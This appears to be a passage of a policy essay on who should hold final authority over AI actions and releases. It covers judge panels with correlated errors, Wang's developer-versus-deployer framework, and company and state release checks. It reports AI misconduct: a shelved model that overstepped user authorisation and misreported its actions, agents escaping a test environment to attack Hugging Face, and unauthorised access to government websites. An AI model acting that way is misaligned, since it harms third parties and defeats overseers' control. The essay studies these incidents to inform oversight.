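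| All three approve | 0.13% | 14.3% |

A majority vote of three judges reduces both false approvals and false blocks. Requiring all three to approve almost eliminates false approvals (0.11³) but nearly triples false blocks (1 − 0.95³). If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a single judge lets about one of them through and blocks about 500 harmless actions. Three judges with vetoes let almost none through but block about 1,425 harmless actions, some 925 more than a single judge, to stop one more dangerous action.

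### Three copies of the same judge

All these gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. If they always make the same ones, three judges approve 11% of dangerous actions and block 5% of harmless ones under any of these rules, just as one judge would, and the agency gains nothing by paying for the other two.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the judges act as one in a share *s* of cases and independently in the rest. When all three must approve, the share of dangerous actions that gets through is

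0.11*s* + 0.11³(1 − *s*).

With no overlap, the failure rate is 0.13%. If the judges act as one in just a tenth of cases, it rises to 1.2%, about nine times as high, and if they do so in half of cases, it rises to 5.6%. Even a little overlap raises the rate sharply because those cases account for almost all the failures.

Judges built on the same model are likely to make many of the same errors, so an appeal to a copy of the first judge achieves little. Ruan and Zhang warn that if all the agents checking a result run on one model, the correlation between their errors approaches 1. They don't measure this correlation, and different instructions might reduce it somewhat. They recommend using models from several providers, partly because one corrupted model could otherwise disable every check.

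Shared models could also cause false alarms in AgentCity's defence against conspiracies, which looks for groups of agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. Agents built on the same model might do this without conspiring, so the system could punish honest owners. Still, such agents shouldn't count as many separate opinions.

Even very different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. If Anthropic's testers had erred independently of the software, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed. They caught only 6, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise.

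The agency could plant errors to measure how much a second judge adds. Suppose two judges review the same 100 planted errors and each misses 11. If their mistakes are independent, they should miss only about one error in common. If they both miss the same 8, adding the second judge only cuts the number of missed errors from 11 to 8, because the two judges make mostly the same mistakes.

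## Who should hold the final say: the developer, the deployer or the state?

Adding a second judge at the benefits agency doesn't settle who picks the judges, writes their instructions and chooses the models they run on. The model's developer, the agency that deploys it and the state, which can make rules for both, each have a claim to that power. People who disagree about who should have it are often talking about two different decisions.

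The final say covers two decisions. The first is whether a company may release a model at all, or give it dangerous tools such as open access to the internet. The second is whether a particular action may go ahead, such as a benefits agency stopping a claimant's payment. Deciding on a release requires knowing what the model can do at its worst, for example whether it could help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and the agency can't easily find that out. Someone deciding whether to stop the payment must check whether the wages in the tax record are the claimant's, which the developer can't do without access to her file. Wrongly stopping a payment hurts one household, but a wrongly approved model reaches all its users at once and can harm people who never use it.

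### Wang's case for the deployer

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, builds a theory on this distinction. Wang compares "frontier-provider sovereignty", which gives the developers of the most capable models a privileged position, with "action-centered deployer sovereignty", which gives the last word on an action to the organisation that authorises it. "Sovereignty" here means the right to allow, delay or refuse an action and to justify the decision later, so it doesn't rule out review by a court. Wang scores both arrangements on six criteria:

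| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they tell apart actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the control still work when an organisation mixes or changes suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
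| Evidentiary closure | Does a record survive that outsiders can examine later? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see dangerous abilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies still more power? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer wins five of the six, most clearly on context. If a company's agent tries to send a file to an outside law firm, the developer's safeguards can refuse a plainly malicious transfer. But they can't determine whether the firm is an approved partner, whether the receiving account is somebody's personal email, or whether a manager has cleared this file for this case. Likewise, the company knows whether a change to a live payment system is routine or could stop customers from paying, but to the developer it looks like any other command.

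Wang then reads public frameworks from five jurisdictions to see whether governments give developers the final say, and finds that they mostly divide responsibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks each organisation to manage risk according to its own needs and tolerance. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents holds the organisations that deploy them accountable. Japan's guidelines address businesses that use AI, and Canada's voluntary code gives developers and managers complementary roles. Only the EU leans towards developers, though it gives deployers duties too.

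I'd expect a guide for businesses that use AI to cover what those businesses should do, so this is modest evidence about who should have the final say.

Accountability also differs from final authority. A bank is accountable for its lending, but a regulator can still overrule it. The EU's AI Act, the exception to Wang's pattern, is the only one of the five frameworks backed by large fines.

Wang concludes that the developer, or some other "upstream" authority, should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, and the deployer should decide on concrete actions. Where an action raises both kinds of risk, both should have to agree. For example, if a university laboratory asked a model to plan an experiment on a dangerous virus, the developer could refuse because of the information the model could provide, and the university could refuse because the laboratory lacks a licence.

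### Costs that fall on strangers

Wang has a stake in the answer because the paper recommends Wang's own design, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches a certificate to each action showing who approved it, under what policy and what happened next. Wang acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Two of the six criteria, portability and evidence, come close to describing the design's purpose, and the scores are Wang's judgments, not measurements. Someone who cared only about who bears the consequences and who sees danger early would find the two sides tied, with each ahead on one criterion.

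Some of the supporting evidence is also open to more than one reading. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. Wang concludes that they need more authority, but one could equally conclude that whoever controls the systems should carry more of the liability. Wang also cites an index of developers' transparency that fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. This drop is a good reason not to trust developers with more power, but the same secrecy means that deployers would be approving the actions of models they know little about.

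The weakest score is the one for consequences. The benefits agency lost almost nothing when it wrongly stopped the claimant's allowance, since the arrears it paid in June were money it already owed. She lost her flat. Deployers often bear only part of the harm they cause, and this affects what they approve. If an action earns the deployer *B* and has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, of which the deployer pays a share *s*, then a deployer that looks only at its own accounts approves when

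*B* > *spH*,

although the action does more good than harm only when *B* > *pH*. Take an action that would earn a company $100,000 and has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage, nine-tenths of it to strangers. The expected damage is $200,000, so the action is a bad idea. But the company's own share is only $20,000, so it goes ahead. Liability law can push *s* closer to 1, provided that the strangers can find out who harmed them and afford to sue.

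Wang also never treats the state as a separate candidate. The paper's main spokesman for developer authority is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But by Wang's account, Amodei wants the most capable models tested and audited, and their release blocked or reversed if they fall short. That proposal takes power away from developers if a government does the blocking.

Developers continue to make decisions after a model goes on sale. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions that Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In Codex, users can't overrule certain rejections while Auto-review is on. Wang says the theory would be undermined if organisations accepted liability for AI actions but preferred to leave final authority with developers permanently. Programmers who let a developer's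 model judge their commands have moved partly towards that arrangement, though they can switch the review off.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has the most elaborate publicly known internal check. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit corporation that builds and sells the models, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described two bodies that review releases. A Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can ignore them. The board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, can delay a release until it is satisfied.

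The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The committee stayed with the nonprofit instead of moving to the corporation. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, republished in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, it can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

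The corporation's directors must also consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions.

The committee's independence is less impressive. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI met that minimum in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit outside the corporation's board. The other nine serve on both boards and are supposed to set aside investors' interests on safety matters.

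It would be hard to prove that an OpenAI director had put the share price ahead of the company's mission. The mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly is a way to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who wanted to approve a risky model for the sake of the share price could give the mission as the reason, and might even believe it.

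### A model that OpenAI turned down

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said that a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to overstep. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch, and that the Wall Street Journal reported more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor.

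So a developer can reject its own product. This one did so at some loss to itself, just before its annual conference for software developers, and acted on knowledge that no customer or regulator had. The case is the best evidence for leaving release decisions with developers, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

First, OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public interest, since few companies would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that customers like but that endangers only people who don't use it would be a harder case. Second, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had just suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them reached an outside chatbot during a test, and Florida, which was already suing the company, had asked a court to bar it from developing new models without more safeguards, according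 to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI would have been as strict without that pressure.

It is also unclear who made the decision. News reports attribute it to the company, and the Safety and Security Committee may never have needed to use its power. In practice, the rejection wasn't final for long. On 17 November, fifty days later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

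### Anthropic's rules for itself

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, people who work for the company decide on releases. According to Wang's summary, the policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires risk reports, approval by executives and, in some cases, outside review.

The company can also rewrite the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that a new version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a respectable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes a safety decision depend on Anthropic's position in a race that Bloomberg describes as a heated battle, with the company about to sell shares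 to the public.

Only the state can remove that excuse, because only it can make every competitor in its territory stop at once. This counts in the state's favour, in addition to its public mandate.

### Outsiders who can refuse and outsiders who can only report

In September 2026, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside the company can watch a model being tested instead of reading about it afterwards, which would help narrow the gap between what developers know and what everyone else knows. But the evaluator would need a separate right to stop a release.

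The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on reporting too. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing. The board can still release a model after the auditor reports that the controls don't work.

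The accord now has some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By that January date, they also "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and common standards would make leniency easier to spot.

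According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme in June that let the government examine the most capable models before release. The law firm reads the accord as a move away from government review and towards companies policing themselves.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, is compulsory, but developers don't need anyone's permission to release a model. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much to a company worth over a trillion dollars. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by a watchdog, the Midas Project, that OpenAI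 hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model. If the complaint is right, the law let the public see that the assessments were missing but didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the models.

The European Commission can go further. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. Unlike the FDA with drugs, it doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release a model without its permission and dispute any objections afterwards.

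| Outside body | Can it stop a release? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the company also gives them a veto | They are there because the company agreed to it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | They report to the company that hires them |
| Federal review before release | No | Companies can decline to take part |
| California's frontier AI law | No | It requires publication and punishes afterwards |
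| A state court | Yes, by injunction | Somebody has to sue and persuade the judge |
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | It normally acts once a model is on the market |

In Liu's terms, every outside power in the table runs by default, meaning that a model goes on sale unless somebody stops it. Only the developer's approval is required before the sale.

### Harm before any release

In the most serious incident of 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. No customer had deployed the agents, so OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, while Hugging Face suffered the damage.

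On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI corporation and the nonprofit supposed to oversee it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments.

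The case weakens the best argument for giving developers the final say, which is that they see danger first. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said that it learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face. A developer may know more than anyone about what its model can do without knowing what the model is doing at a given moment.

It also exposes a gap in Wang's division of labour. A company that runs a powerful model in its own laboratory is neither releasing it nor serving a customer, so a check at the point of sale comes too late. OpenAI's committee at least has authority over the development as well as the release of models. For outsiders, the nearest equivalent so far is a court order, which California and Florida are both seeking. A regulator could instead require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before running agents with hacking skills, much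 as an authority inspects a laboratory before it handles dangerous viruses.

### The state's mandate and its temptations

A government answers to voters, who include the people a model might harm, whereas neither OpenAI's directors nor the manager of a company that buys AI does. But governments can also fail by doing nothing. Trump has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News. Even if voters replace a president who is wrong about this, they may not be able to recall a model that has already been released.

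The opposite danger is a government that uses AI too effectively. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that American presidents have been restrained in practice partly because they can't control millions of officials. There are too few officers to enforce every law, so they choose which cases to pursue, and some show mercy. Software could remove that limit. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a president orders a single system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each of them, which officers carry out without question. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so punishing all of them would make the law harsher even if its text stayed the same.

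Rozenshtein says the deeper change is about control, because AI could stand in for the president in decisions across the government. The lecture is a forecast, and courts, legislators and programmers might all resist. But the benefits agency shows how this could work. A minister who wanted fewer people on benefits would once have had to persuade hundreds of caseworkers, but with a single software judge, the minister would need only one edit to its instructions, which would take effect by the next morning.

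The benefits agency is part of the state, so its authority as deployer is also state authority. Wang lists public agencies among the deployers that should have the last word, and the argument from context applies to them as well as to banks. But a bank has an outside regulator, and an agency needs an equivalent, such as a tribunal that the minister doesn't control.

For releases, a state power to refuse a dangerous model is easier to defend than a power to dictate what models say or whom they serve. A government could still abuse the power to refuse, by holding up a company that annoyed it or too easily approving one that lent it a model for surveillance. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court would make such abuse harder. The developer should keep its own right to refuse, so that a release needs approval from both the developer and the state. Two vetoes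 will sometimes keep a safe and useful model off the market. That seems acceptable for the few models that could cause widespread harm, but much less so for routine software, such as a program that sorts invoices.

### What people affected can do

If the developer decides, people outside the company can do very little. OpenAI's mission mentions all of humanity, but the public can't appeal to its safety committee. In the United States, an attorney general can usually enforce a charity's purpose, but members of the public can't. People may not even learn that they have something to complain about. For example, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, including in an incident in June 2026, and the company told Australia in September by emailing a public mailbox.

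Giving the deployer the final say helps people who already have a relationship with it. The benefits claimant can go to her tribunal, and a bank's customer can complain to the bank. A stranger whose records leak in a transfer between two companies has no comparable way to complain. Wang's certificates wouldn't change this on their own, because they are meant for the organisation that uses the software and for its auditors and customers.

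People have the most influence when the state holds the final say, though it is often indirect. They can vote, press a regulator to act and challenge some of its decisions in court. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system they believe breaks the rules, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. Neither kind of complaint obliges the authority that receives it to withdraw the system or model.

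A release committee, whether it belongs to the company or the state, couldn't hear from everyone a model might affect, but it could hear from someone whose job is to speak for them. The US surveillance court appoints outside advisers for much the same reason. Before the next Astra, such an adviser could read the test results, ask a company like Hugging Face what happened last time, and argue against release.
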